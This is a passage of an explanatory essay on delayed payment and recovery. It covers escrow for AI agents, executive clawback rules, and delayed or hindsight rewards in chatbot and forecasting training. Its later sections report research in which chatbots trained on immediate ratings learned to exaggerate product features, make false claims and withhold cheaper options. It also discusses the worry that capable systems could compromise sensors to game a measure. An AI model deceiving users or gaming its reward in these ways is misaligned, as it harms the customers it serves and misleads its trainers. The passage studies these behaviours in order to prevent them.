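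Refunding the fee may also cover only a small part of the damage, for example if an agent paid $50 to tidy a database deletes it. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) therefore adds an underwriter to the escrow. The customer pays a premium, the business supplying the agent locks up collateral, and the underwriter compensates the customer if the task fails. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) uses collateral to cover a limited amount of harm and sends disputes to UMA and Kleros, two blockchain services for settling contested claims. In trials on a database, this approach substantially reduced uncompensated harm. The contracts have run only on a test network, so it is still unclear how people would behave with real money at stake.

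A simpler kind of escrow is already in use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied payments to AI agents on public blockchains and found that some go straight to the agent while others pass through escrow. One protocol, ACP, uses the same escrow contract for all jobs. The contract records the client, the provider, an expiry date and, if the parties want one, an evaluator. It pays the provider, minus platform and evaluator fees, if the job succeeds, and refunds the client if the job fails or expires. Making the evaluator optional keeps small jobs cheap, but nobody independent judges the quality of a job without one. Because all jobs share the contract, a flaw in it could affect all of them.

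### Wrong decisions, idle money and late defects

In the table at the start, the third party always judges correctly. Suppose instead that it misjudges a fraction e of cases, whether or not the work was done. A programmer who builds the site then earns 1,000(1 − e) − 600 on average, and one who delivers nothing earns 1,000e. Building the site earns more only if e is below 20%. If the work costs the programmer $900 instead of $600, the limit falls to 5%, so escrow needs a more accurate judge when profit margins are thin. A third party who takes bribes weakens the incentive in the same way as one who makes mistakes. For some work, such as long-range strategic advice, nobody may be able to judge well enough within a reasonable time.

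Waiting also costs the payee money. If the sellers of the $50 million company could earn 6% a year elsewhere, a year's escrow of $5 million costs them $300,000, less any interest the account pays. The delay is harder on small builders because they need the cash for wages and materials. Many told the UK government that retentions reduced their working capital.

A shorter escrow costs less, but more defects surface after it ends. In SRS Acquiom's *2025 M&A Deal Terms Quick Reference* (2025), 31% of the 2024 deals gave buyers 12 months to make general claims about false statements, 27% gave them 18 months and 9% gave them longer. The escrow can end before the right to claim does. In Seyfarth's uninsured deals, the median escrow lasted 12 months and the median claim period was 15 months. A buyer on those terms who discovers a false statement in month 14 can still make a claim, but has to collect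 from sellers who have already received the escrow money.

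## Paying now and recovering the money later

Anyone who relies on a clawback starts out like a company buyer whose escrow has ended, because the other party already has the money. The advantages are that no money sits idle and that the right to recover it can last much longer than most people would agree to wait for their pay.

Under the British bank rules, only £117,000 of the manager's £1 million bonus remains unvested after the third anniversary, yet the Prudential Regulation Authority found that more than half of bad outcomes took longer than three years to come to light. The bank keeps the right to recover the rest, including the £532,000 it paid at the start, for at least seven years.

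### From misconduct to honest mistakes

American clawback law covers listed companies in general, and it depends on a restatement, a company's formal correction of accounts it has already published. Congress first required executives to repay bonuses after a restatement when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 304 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Forfeiture of certain bonuses and profits*, applies when the restatement results from misconduct. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay all bonuses and share awards they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts, plus any profit they made from selling the company's shares in that period.

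Section 304 does not specify whose misconduct counts. In *SEC v. Baker* (2012), a federal court in Texas agreed with the SEC that the two officers owe the money even if they did nothing wrong themselves, according to an article on vLex. But someone must have committed misconduct, so the officers owe nothing for an honest accounting error.

Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 dropped the misconduct condition. Under the U.S. Code's *Recovery of erroneously awarded compensation policy* (2015), a listed company must have a policy of recovering incentive pay from the previous three years from any current or former executive officer after a restatement. The amount is usually smaller than under section 304, because executives return only the excess over what they would have received under the corrected accounts. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*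 (2022) cites a Senate committee's view that it is unfair to shareholders if executives keep pay they received by mistake, a reason that applies whether or not the executives were at fault.

The SEC took 12 years to put section 954 into effect. It proposed a rule in 2015, reopened the proposal for comment in 2021 and 2022, and adopted Rule 10D-1 in October 2022. The vote was three to two, and the dissenters objected that the rule was too broad and too prescriptive, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules On Compensation Clawbacks*. The rule requires stock exchanges to refuse to list any company that doesn't adopt a recovery policy and comply with it.

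### Which errors count, and how far back

The SEC's *Exchange Act Rule 10D-1* covers restatements that correct material errors in earlier accounts, which lawyers call "Big R" restatements. It also covers "little r" restatements, which correct errors too small to matter in the years they occurred. For example, if a company with annual profits of $100 million overstates them by $3 million a year for five years, no single year is badly wrong, but correcting all $15 million at once would distort the current year's profit. According to Mondaq, SEC staff estimated that there may be roughly three times as many "little r" restatements as "Big R" ones.

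The company must examine pay from the three completed financial years before the date it had to prepare the restatement. That date is when the board concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that a restatement was necessary, unless a court or regulator ordered one earlier. Filing late therefore doesn't change which years are covered. In the SEC's example, a company reaches this conclusion in November 2024 and files the new accounts in January 2025, so its recovery policy applies to pay from 2021, 2022 and 2023.

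Under the American rule, pay belongs to the year in which the executive met the financial target, even if the company hands it over later. Suppose an executive earns share units on the results for 2020 to 2022 but has to stay until the end of 2024 to collect them. If the company decides in 2023 that it must restate those results, it reduces the number of units it will deliver. A British bank would call this reduction malus, but the American rule treats it as part of the same recovery.

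Pay that doesn't depend on a financial measure is exempt, including salary, a bonus for opening a certain number of stores, and shares that vest just because the executive stays. The exempt part can be large. The 2025 proxy statement of the department store Macy's, available on FinancialReports, values the share units granted to its chief executive in fiscal 2024 at about $12.3 million, including about $5.2 million in units that vest with time alone.

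The bigger limitation is that Rule 10D-1 does not recover pay for a bad outcome if the company measured the proxy correctly, because a restatement only corrects errors in the accounts. Suppose a bank reports a profit on new loans using estimates that were reasonable at the time, and many of the borrowers default three years later. The bank records the losses when they arise and does not restate the old accounts, so its executives keep their bonuses.

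### A bonus on profit of 100, restated to 80

Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million, pays an executive a $2 million bonus and later restates the profit to $80 million. If B(x) is the bonus due on a profit of x million dollars, the company has to recover

B(100) − B(80)

The result depends on how the company calculates the bonus.

| Bonus formula | Paid on $100 million | Due on $80 million | To recover |
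|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of profit | $2 million | $1.6 million | $400,000 |
| $2 million if profit reaches $90 million, otherwise nothing | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| 2.5% of profit, up to $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $0 |

Boards often adjust the bonus that the formula produces. In one of the SEC's examples, the formula produces $3,000 but the board pays only $2,000. With the corrected profit, the formula would have produced $1,800, so the company recovers $200. In another example, the board adds $1,000 to the $3,000 and pays $4,000. The company then recovers $1,200, provided that the bonus plan would still have allowed the extra $1,000 with the corrected profit.

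In 2025, Macy's had to recalculate executives' cash bonuses because it had based them partly on a measure of 2023 earnings that it had overstated by about $81 million (Fortune, 2025). The correction reduced the payout from 60.47% of the target bonus to 51.59%, according to Yahoo Finance's *Macy's claws back over $600K in exec bonuses*. The excess was $609,613, or about 15% of the original bonuses, which implies that they totaled about $4.15 million.

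David Swartz, an analyst at Morningstar, told Retail Dive that the recovery "isn't exactly a penalty — it's collection of overpayments". That weakens it as a deterrent. Suppose an executive inflates profit to gain an extra $400,000 and expects the company to discover this in time with probability q. If repayment is the only consequence and we ignore taxes, the executive gains $400,000(1 − q) on average, which is positive unless discovery is certain. In Becker and Stigler's model, by contrast, a corrupt inspector who is caught loses much more than the bribe. Executives can also face a real penalty through dismissal, prosecution or a claim under section 304.

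### Pay that depends on the share price

Many companies base awards on share price or total shareholder return, which adds dividends to the change in price. A survey cited by the SEC found that 74% of a representative sample of S&P 500 companies compared their shareholder return with that of other companies when setting long-term awards. SEC staff found that 42% of 145 randomly chosen companies of all sizes used share price or shareholder return somewhere in their incentive pay. Corrected accounts show the right profit, but not what the share price would have been if investors had known it.

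Suppose an executive receives 100,000 shares because the price ends the year at $52, above a target of $50. The company later lowers its reported profit for that year by 20%. If it assumes the share price would have been 20% lower too, the corrected price is $41.60 and the executive owes back all the shares. The company could instead base the correction on how investors reacted to the news. If the price fell by 3% more than the market on the day of the announcement, taking 3% off the year-end price gives $50.44, and the executive keeps all the shares, worth $5.2 million at the original year-end price.

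Both methods can mislead. Investors may have cared more about the company's prospects than about last year's profit. The fall in the share price on the day may overstate the effect of the error if it includes fear of lawsuits, or understate it if investors had guessed the news earlier. The SEC requires a "reasonable estimate" and makes the company send its calculations to the stock exchange. Several companies and advisers asked the SEC to approve a method, but it refused because that method might have become a standard for everyone. A board that would prefer not to recover the money therefore has some room to choose a method that suits it.

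### How often companies recover pay

Recoveries under the rule are still rare. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) counted eight in 2025 and two in 2024. For scale, the SEC counted roughly 5,300 listed companies in 2021. In 2025, 235 companies ticked a box on their annual report saying they had corrected an error, and 90 ticked another saying they had to analyse whether executives owed money. Fewer than one in ten of those 90 recovered any, although four companies said that year that they had not finished the analysis.

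Some errors do not affect the measure used to set a bonus, and others leave a capped bonus unchanged. The rule also applies only to pay received since the exchanges' new standards took effect in late 2023. Bryce Schonberger of the Leeds School of Business points out that restatements often take years to surface. The number of recoveries may therefore rise as the rule covers more years of pay.

Including smaller errors can add recoveries such as the one at Macy's. The company's proxy statement attributes the recovery to "revisions to correct an error", and "revision" is another name for a little r restatement. The executives received the bonuses in April 2024, according to CFO Dive. They still owed the full $609,613 at the end of the company's 2024 financial year. By 1 April 2025, they owed $352,093, so the company had collected about 42% within two months. It planned to seek the rest that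 year.

Wells Fargo took back far more after its staff opened millions of bogus accounts. By April 2017 the bank's board had recovered or cancelled $69 million of pay from John Stumpf, the former chief executive, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the division involved, according to DW. But much of this had never been paid out. MPR News' *Wells Fargo claws back $75 million from top execs in sales scandal* (2017) reports that Tolstedt's latest loss, of $47.3 million, was in stock options. KPBS (2017) reports that Stumpf was to repay $28 million, which was closer to a true clawback.

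The Wells Fargo board acted because of sales practices and poor management. Rule 10D-1 would not apply to such a case unless the company also had to restate its accounts. The board was under unusual pressure. The bank had paid $185 million in fines, several authorities were still investigating it, and two shareholder advisory firms had recommended voting out several directors.

On 13 November 2026, the SEC proposed changes to its disclosure rules that would make recoveries harder to count. The changes would remove the boxes from annual reports and reduce what companies disclose about recoveries, but would leave the duty to recover pay unchanged, according to Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). The SEC cannot abolish that duty because it comes from section 954. At a roundtable before the proposal, several panelists described significant difficulties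 with the clawback requirements, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026). Comments on the proposal are due by 19 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026).

### Getting the money from the executive

An executive who must repay $400,000 may have already spent it on a house. If the executive still works for the company, they may agree to deduct the money from future pay. A former executive has no future pay to deduct it from, so the company may need to sue. Executives who stand to lose pay also have a reason to resist a restatement.

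Tax adds to the difficulty. If the executive paid 40% tax on the $400,000, they kept only $240,000, but Rule 10D-1 requires them to return the full $400,000. Unless the tax authority gives relief, they lose $160,000 of their own money. Some companies and lawyers told the SEC that this could be punitive. The SEC replied that recovering less would make shareholders provide the relief that a tax authority had chosen not to give, and that calculating each executive's tax would burden companies.

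The tax loss does make the rule a stronger deterrent. An executive who inflates profit now gains $240,000 after tax if nobody finds out and loses $160,000 if the company recovers the money. The expected gain is

240,000(1 − q) − 160,000q = 240,000 − 400,000q

so cheating no longer pays when the chance of recovery is above 60%. But an executive who made an honest mistake, or had nothing to do with the error, bears the same loss.

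Boards also have reasons not to pursue a claim. Suppose a lawsuit over the $400,000 would cost $150,000 and have a 70% chance of success. The company would gain $130,000 on average, or about a tenth of a cent per share if it has 100 million shares. The directors would have to sue someone who may still be running the company and draw attention to an error they failed to notice. They benefit from threatening to recover the money before an error happens, but may prefer to drop the matter afterwards. An executive who expects this has little reason to fear the threat.

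Rule 10D-1 therefore takes most of the decision away from them. The independent directors can give up a claim only if recovery would do one of the following:

- cost more in payments to outsiders, such as lawyers, than the company would recover, and the company has already made a reasonable attempt;
- break a law of the company's home country that was in force before 28 November 2022;
- probably cost a broad employee retirement plan its tax status.

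The $150,000 lawsuit does not qualify, and neither embarrassment nor lost management time is a valid reason. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a staff guide with the same title as the 2022 release, adds that companies must disclose how much remains unpaid. If an executive whose pay the company reports individually has owed money for 180 days or more, the company must disclose that debt separately. An exchange can delist a company that ignores its own policy, but delisting would hurt the shareholders the rule is supposed to benefit.

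The company also cannot protect executives from the loss by reimbursing them, paying for insurance, or awarding a new cash bonus and canceling it against the debt. The SEC's ban also covers a raise the next year meant to make up for the loss, but it would be hard to prove why the board had approved it.

### British banks and private equity funds

Managers of private equity funds, which buy companies with investors' money and sell them later, may also have to return pay. The table compares the funds' usual terms with the American and British rules.

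| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 | UK bank rules | Private equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Restatement due to misconduct | Restatement, including smaller corrections | Misbehaviour, material error or failure of risk management | Manager has received too large a share of the fund's total profit |
| Who repays | Chief executive and chief financial officer | All executive officers | Material risk takers | The fund's manager |
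| Period | 12 months after the faulty accounts | Three financial years | At least seven years | Usually the life of the fund |
| Amount | All incentive pay, plus profit on share sales | The excess | Up to the whole bonus | The excess, often limited to what is left after tax |

A British bank doesn't need a restatement to recover a bonus, so the British rules could cover misconduct like that at Wells Fargo. They also cover older bonuses. If an American company discovers in November 2026 that its 2021 profit was wrong, Rule 10D-1 covers pay from 2023 to 2025 but not the 2021 bonus. A British bank that awarded a bonus for 2021 in early 2022 can try to recover it until at least early 2029. However, the bank has to establish one of the triggers in the table, which gives the employee more to dispute than in the American case, where the company only has to recalculate the pay.

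The private equity clawback comes closest to paying for the outcome itself. Suppose a manager is entitled to 20% of a fund's total profit, and the fund buys two companies for $50 million each. In year three it sells the first for $100 million, and the manager receives $10 million of the $50 million profit. In year eight it sells the second for $20 million, a loss of $30 million. That reduces the total profit to $20 million and the manager's share to $4 million, so the manager has to return $6 million. Nobody has to find an error or prove fault, because the sale prices show what each company was worth.

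Collecting can still be difficult. If the second company had become worthless, the manager would owe the whole $10 million, but if repayment were capped at after-tax pay and the tax rate were 25%, the investors could recover only $7.5 million. The fund may also have divided the money among several people, some of whom have left by year eight. To reduce this risk, some funds ask those people for personal guarantees or keep part of each payment in escrow. Others pay the manager no share of the profit until the investors have recovered all the money they put in, which makes a large repayment less likely but means the manager again has to wait to be paid.

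## Rewarding AI systems after the consequences are seen

A private equity manager's final pay depends on what the companies sold for, but chatbot developers usually set the reward much earlier, when the conversation ends. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that predicts these preferences, and trains the chatbot to score well on it.

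Someone who rates shopping advice before the product arrives can only rate how good they expect the purchase to be. A chatbot can raise that rating by giving better advice or by exaggerating how good the product is, and exaggerating is often easier. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people or systems try to maximise it.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings collected during a conversation can mislead when the user learns something important only by following the advice. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) extends the concern to slower effects on users' thinking, relationships, emotional well-being and sense of identity. Developers still have practical reasons to rely on early ratings. According to *Position* (2026), companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find it hard to turn them into frequent training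 signals, while usage-based pricing rewards them for keeping users engaged.

### Three ways to delay the reward

Suppose a bank wants to train the loan-approval system described earlier by rewarding it for repayments. The simplest method is to store each application with the system's decision and attach a reward when the borrower repays or defaults. The reward then reflects what happened, but waiting for it causes the slow learning and credit-assignment problem already discussed. Waiting also gives a capable system time to interfere with the later check.

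The stored decisions also come from an older policy. If that policy approved a certain kind of application with probability 0.5 and the current one would with probability 0.1, a standard correction multiplies the training update by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The more the policy has changed, the more these multipliers vary and the noisier the training becomes.

Alternatively, the bank can give a provisional reward at once and correct it later. Online advertisers face a similar delay when they predict which clicks will lead to purchases. Suppose 100 people click on an advert, six buy on the first day and four more buy within a month. A model trained on the first day's data learns a purchase rate of 6% instead of 10%. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) calls the late buyers "fake negatives". The errors are all undercounts, because later data can add purchases but not remove them.

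Waiting longer reduces these errors but leaves the model with older data. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) handles this trade-off by training a separate predictor for each of several time windows. Each predictor counts a click as a failure only after its window has passed without a purchase, so the predictors for short windows can learn from recent clicks before the longer windows end.

A provisional reward can also be a running estimate. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) studied a recommendation system meant to maximize users' long-term satisfaction, which took weeks to measure. The method combines early signs with the results so far, and revises its estimate as more results arrive. In a live test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, it did better than relying on early signs alone or waiting for the full result. A system that stores a separate estimate for each item can revise it easily, without the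 retraining that a large neural network would need.

The third method is to simulate the outcome and show it to the rater. Nobody has to wait for the real outcome or suffer a bad one, and the trainer can explore decisions that nobody has actually made. But the trainer has to build and run the simulator, and the reward is only as good as the simulator's predictions.

Checking those predictions is difficult. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tested a simulator of users by changing five-star ratings in a user's history to one star. The simulator then predicted much less interest in similar items, as expected, but the test did not show that real users would react the same way. *Augur* (2026) gave four language models product and policy decisions to judge, with and without a simulation of people's reactions. The average improvement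 was below the six-percentage-point threshold that the researchers had set in advance. The simulation helped most where the models could infer least from the decision itself.

### Foresight and hindsight values

The most direct test of simulated outcomes for chatbots comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They define a user's utility as the discounted sum of rewards after the conversation ends at time k:

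U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what the user does, θ stands for the user's preferences and N is how far ahead the calculation looks. Write EU(s, z) for the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind z. The two values are then:

Foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

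Hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

The distribution b is what the user believes about the world after the conversation. P is what a separate world model predicts from its own information w, which need not include the conversation. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value just by changing the user's beliefs, but to raise the hindsight value it has to change what the user does.

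Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, and the only one on sale has a listing that doesn't give its resolution. Forty percent of such sets are 8K. Buying one is worth +1 to the customer if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, and leaving without one is worth 0. An honest chatbot says it doesn't know the resolution. Buying then has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the customer leaves and both values are 0.

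A chatbot that exaggerates convinces the customer that the chance is 90%, and the customer buys. The foresight value is now 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −0.2. Training therefore rewards the exaggeration if it uses the foresight value and the admission if it uses the hindsight value.

### The shopping-assistant experiment

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop with ten product categories. In each conversation, a customer chooses among three items, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees a table of all the features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wants the lowest price.

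The customer can buy one item or none. The researchers score the result as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the item doesn't meet the requirement;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid.

If two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

Two small language models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, were the chatbots. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the outcome, and chose which of two shops had given better service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. Under ordinary RLHF, the larger model was given only the conversations to judge. Under "partial hindsight", it was also given the outcome of the customer's purchase. In an "oracle" version, it was given all the information.

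The researchers tried two main training methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) fits a reward model and uses it to score new responses as the chatbot produces them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot directly from the stored comparisons. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
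|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate feedback were nearly always delighted, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The harm was greater with PPO, perhaps because that method lets a chatbot keep finding new ways to score well with the reward model. Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern, with immediate satisfaction rising as utility fell.

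In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 set and claimed that it had 8K, although its resolution was unspecified, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 set.

The effects extended beyond shopping. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before the shopping training, 0.43 after training with ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after the hindsight version. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later examined the models trained with ordinary RLHF and found a systematic shift towards indifference to the truth.

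### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and divided them among ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO.

Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

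| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots and might have chosen the worse one. Participants' immediate ratings were correlated with true utility for the hindsight chatbot, but had no significant correlation with it for the ordinary chatbot.

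The gaps in hindsight rating and utility are much too large to be due to chance. But participants weren't spending their own money, and the researchers assigned them their requirements. The study also took only about five minutes, so participants learned the outcome within minutes. A real customer who rates a purchase a month later may have forgotten the conversation, or may blame the chatbot for a late delivery. The experiment is good evidence that ratings improve when people know the outcome, but weaker evidence about ratings collected after a real delay.

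The training depended on a simulated judge. To check it, the researchers asked 30 people to compare two shops in each of ten scenarios. The judge's choice matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's in 95% of cases. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and people have little to disagree about when shopping for a specified feature.

### When an imperfect simulator is good enough

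A simulator can be wrong about the world and still remove the chatbot's reason to exaggerate. In the television example, the true chance of 8K is 40%. If the simulator uses a chance of q, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, a purchase scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. That is below zero whenever q is below 50%, so the chatbot still scores better by being honest if the simulator wrongly uses 25% or 45%.

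Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own model, which is less accurate and a tenth of the size. Under PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

The argument fails if the simulator's error changes which behaviour scores best. If it estimates a 60% chance of 8K, a purchase scores 0.2 and training favours exaggeration again. Random errors may cancel out over many products, but consistent ones do not. A simulator that overrates one brand will train the chatbot to recommend that brand. Keeping the simulator separate stops the chatbot from creating errors during a conversation, but not from learning to exploit existing ones.

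It also fails if the simulator takes the chatbot's claims in the conversation as true. If a false claim raises the simulator's estimate from 40% to 90%, exaggeration earns 0.8, the same as under foresight. The developer therefore has to keep the chatbot's claims out of the simulator's prompt.

Showing only part of the outcome can allow another kind of deception. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight named only the $950 model as suitable, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so the customer could not tell that a cheaper model would also have met it. The purchase had a fairly high utility of 0.81 (770/950), even though the customer paid $180 more than necessary.

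Finally, the simulation may stop too early. Liang and colleagues show that ignoring everything after step N can distort the difference in utility between two chatbots by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

If rewards run from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, this limit is about 6.3 for a 10-step simulation and 0.09 for a 50-step one. A simulator that covers only the first week after a purchase can therefore miss most of the harm from a loan the customer took out to pay for it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture the consequences of decisions that unfold over many stages.

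### Training on forecasts after they resolve

Trainers can reward a model's forecasts against real outcomes without a long wait by asking about past events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether the US government would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model sees only news published by 15 January. A trainer working in the summer already knows the answer, so the model can forecast and be rewarded within minutes. The trainer has to use a model that finished its original training before the event, and keep later news away from it.

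This shortcut works because the forecast has no effect on the event. A bank cannot do the same with its old loan files, because they don't show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, a shop's records don't show what a customer would have bought if given different advice. In those cases a trainer has to wait for new outcomes or simulate them.

The usual reward for a forecast is −(p − y)², where p is the probability the model gives and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of (p − y)² is the Brier score, and lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. This scoring rule is "proper", meaning a forecaster maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true belief.

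In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) applied this reward to 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a market where traders bet on events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each question once, in date order. They found that the usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), made the model overconfident.

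GRPO has the model make several forecasts for each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each forecast's difference from that average by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%. The 90% forecast gets an average reward of −0.09 and the 100% forecast gets −0.10, so training should favor the 90% forecast. But with only two forecasts, the division gives +1 to the better one and −1 to the other, whatever the size of the gap. The 100% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is nine times in ten, so training reinforces it.

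Under the standard version, 39.3% of forecasts gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, 7.9% did, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers penalized such answers and added 100,000 computer-generated questions. Their best system, which combined seven forecasts for each question, scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

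Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) later obtained larger gains in *Future-as-Label*, where they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news reports. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times its size scored 0.211. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell by about half.

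Another language model decided how each event had turned out, without seeing the forecasts. Its mistakes add noise, but the forecaster cannot persuade it, just as it cannot persuade a simulator that never reads the conversation. The choice of this model still matters. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Pro settling a question by checking only that a web page's "last updated" date fell in the right period.

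The forecasting company Mantic reported a similar improvement in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, it gained only about three points. A late reward evidently improves a model more when the model has good information at the time of the forecast.

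In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) went further by letting the model search for its own information during training. Filters blocked any page that revealed what happened after the forecast date. Training on 2,113 questions cut the model's calibration error by 31% and reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. Its score of 0.254 was slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. The test was hard because the researchers had left out questions on which the market was nearly certain and had hidden the market price.

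Rewards based on a single outcome are noisy. The right forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but whenever a six comes up, a forecast of 100% earns more. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much this noise impairs learning, using school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model received rewards based on the correct answer. Others received rewards based on a random yes or no, with the correct answer used as the percentage chance of a yes. After 512 problems, the first model got about 75% right and the others averaged about 65%, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for formatting its answers properly.

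Levy therefore replaced the outcome with the current Polymarket price, a provisional reward that is available immediately. After training on 512 questions, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters matched market prices more closely than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison favours Levy's model because it was trained to match those prices, and a model trained this way will also copy the market's mistakes. When Levy trained on real outcomes instead, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. This result is weakened by a note Levy added in October 2026, which says that the outcome-based experiments used the version of GRPO that harms calibration. The gains in *Future-as-Label* and at Mantic also suggest that training on outcomes can work with several thousand questions and a larger model.

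Using more questions reduces the noise, but a lucky guess can still get the same reward as a sound forecast. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 attempts by AI agents at 30 live Polymarket questions. The agents predicted the right outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a modest advantage for good reasoning, but the researchers concluded that they should reward the reasoning and leave the outcome out of training.

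## Judging each step in advance and ignoring the outcome

In 2022, before Chai and colleagues made their proposal, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gave two broader reasons for leaving outcomes out of training. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote it for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. One reason is that the outcomes of many important tasks arrive too late to learn from. A video recommender can learn from results within minutes, but a trainer who wants good forecasts of a vaccine's effects over several decades would have to wait that long for the first reward. Policy, institutional planning and AI safety research have the same problem. If developers train only on outcomes, AI will improve fastest at jobs with quick results, such as persuading people in short conversations.

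The other reason is that a capable system will treat any measure of the outcome as a target. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect a capable enough system to eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that raises the score more easily than doing the job. Waiting longer does not solve this, because the trainer still has to measure the outcome somehow.

One proposal is to reward the way a system works instead of its results. People often trust work before they see its result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Similarly, an AI that advises a company on hiring and product launches could learn to recommend decisions that look good to a human supervisor, who would use other AI tools to examine each one beforehand. The company's later profits would not affect the training. The hard part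 is breaking a long task into short steps that someone can judge separately.

A bank that judged its loan officers this way would reward them for careful files and ignore whether borrowers repaid. The New England pilot described earlier is a warning, because defaults rose even though the bank reviewed the officers' approvals.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that competition favours outcome-based systems. Tuning a whole system to one measure almost always improves that measure, and systems tuned this way have replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. One reader replied that anyone running a process-based system would face the same pressure. Another suggested that people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome better.

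### How MONA looks ahead

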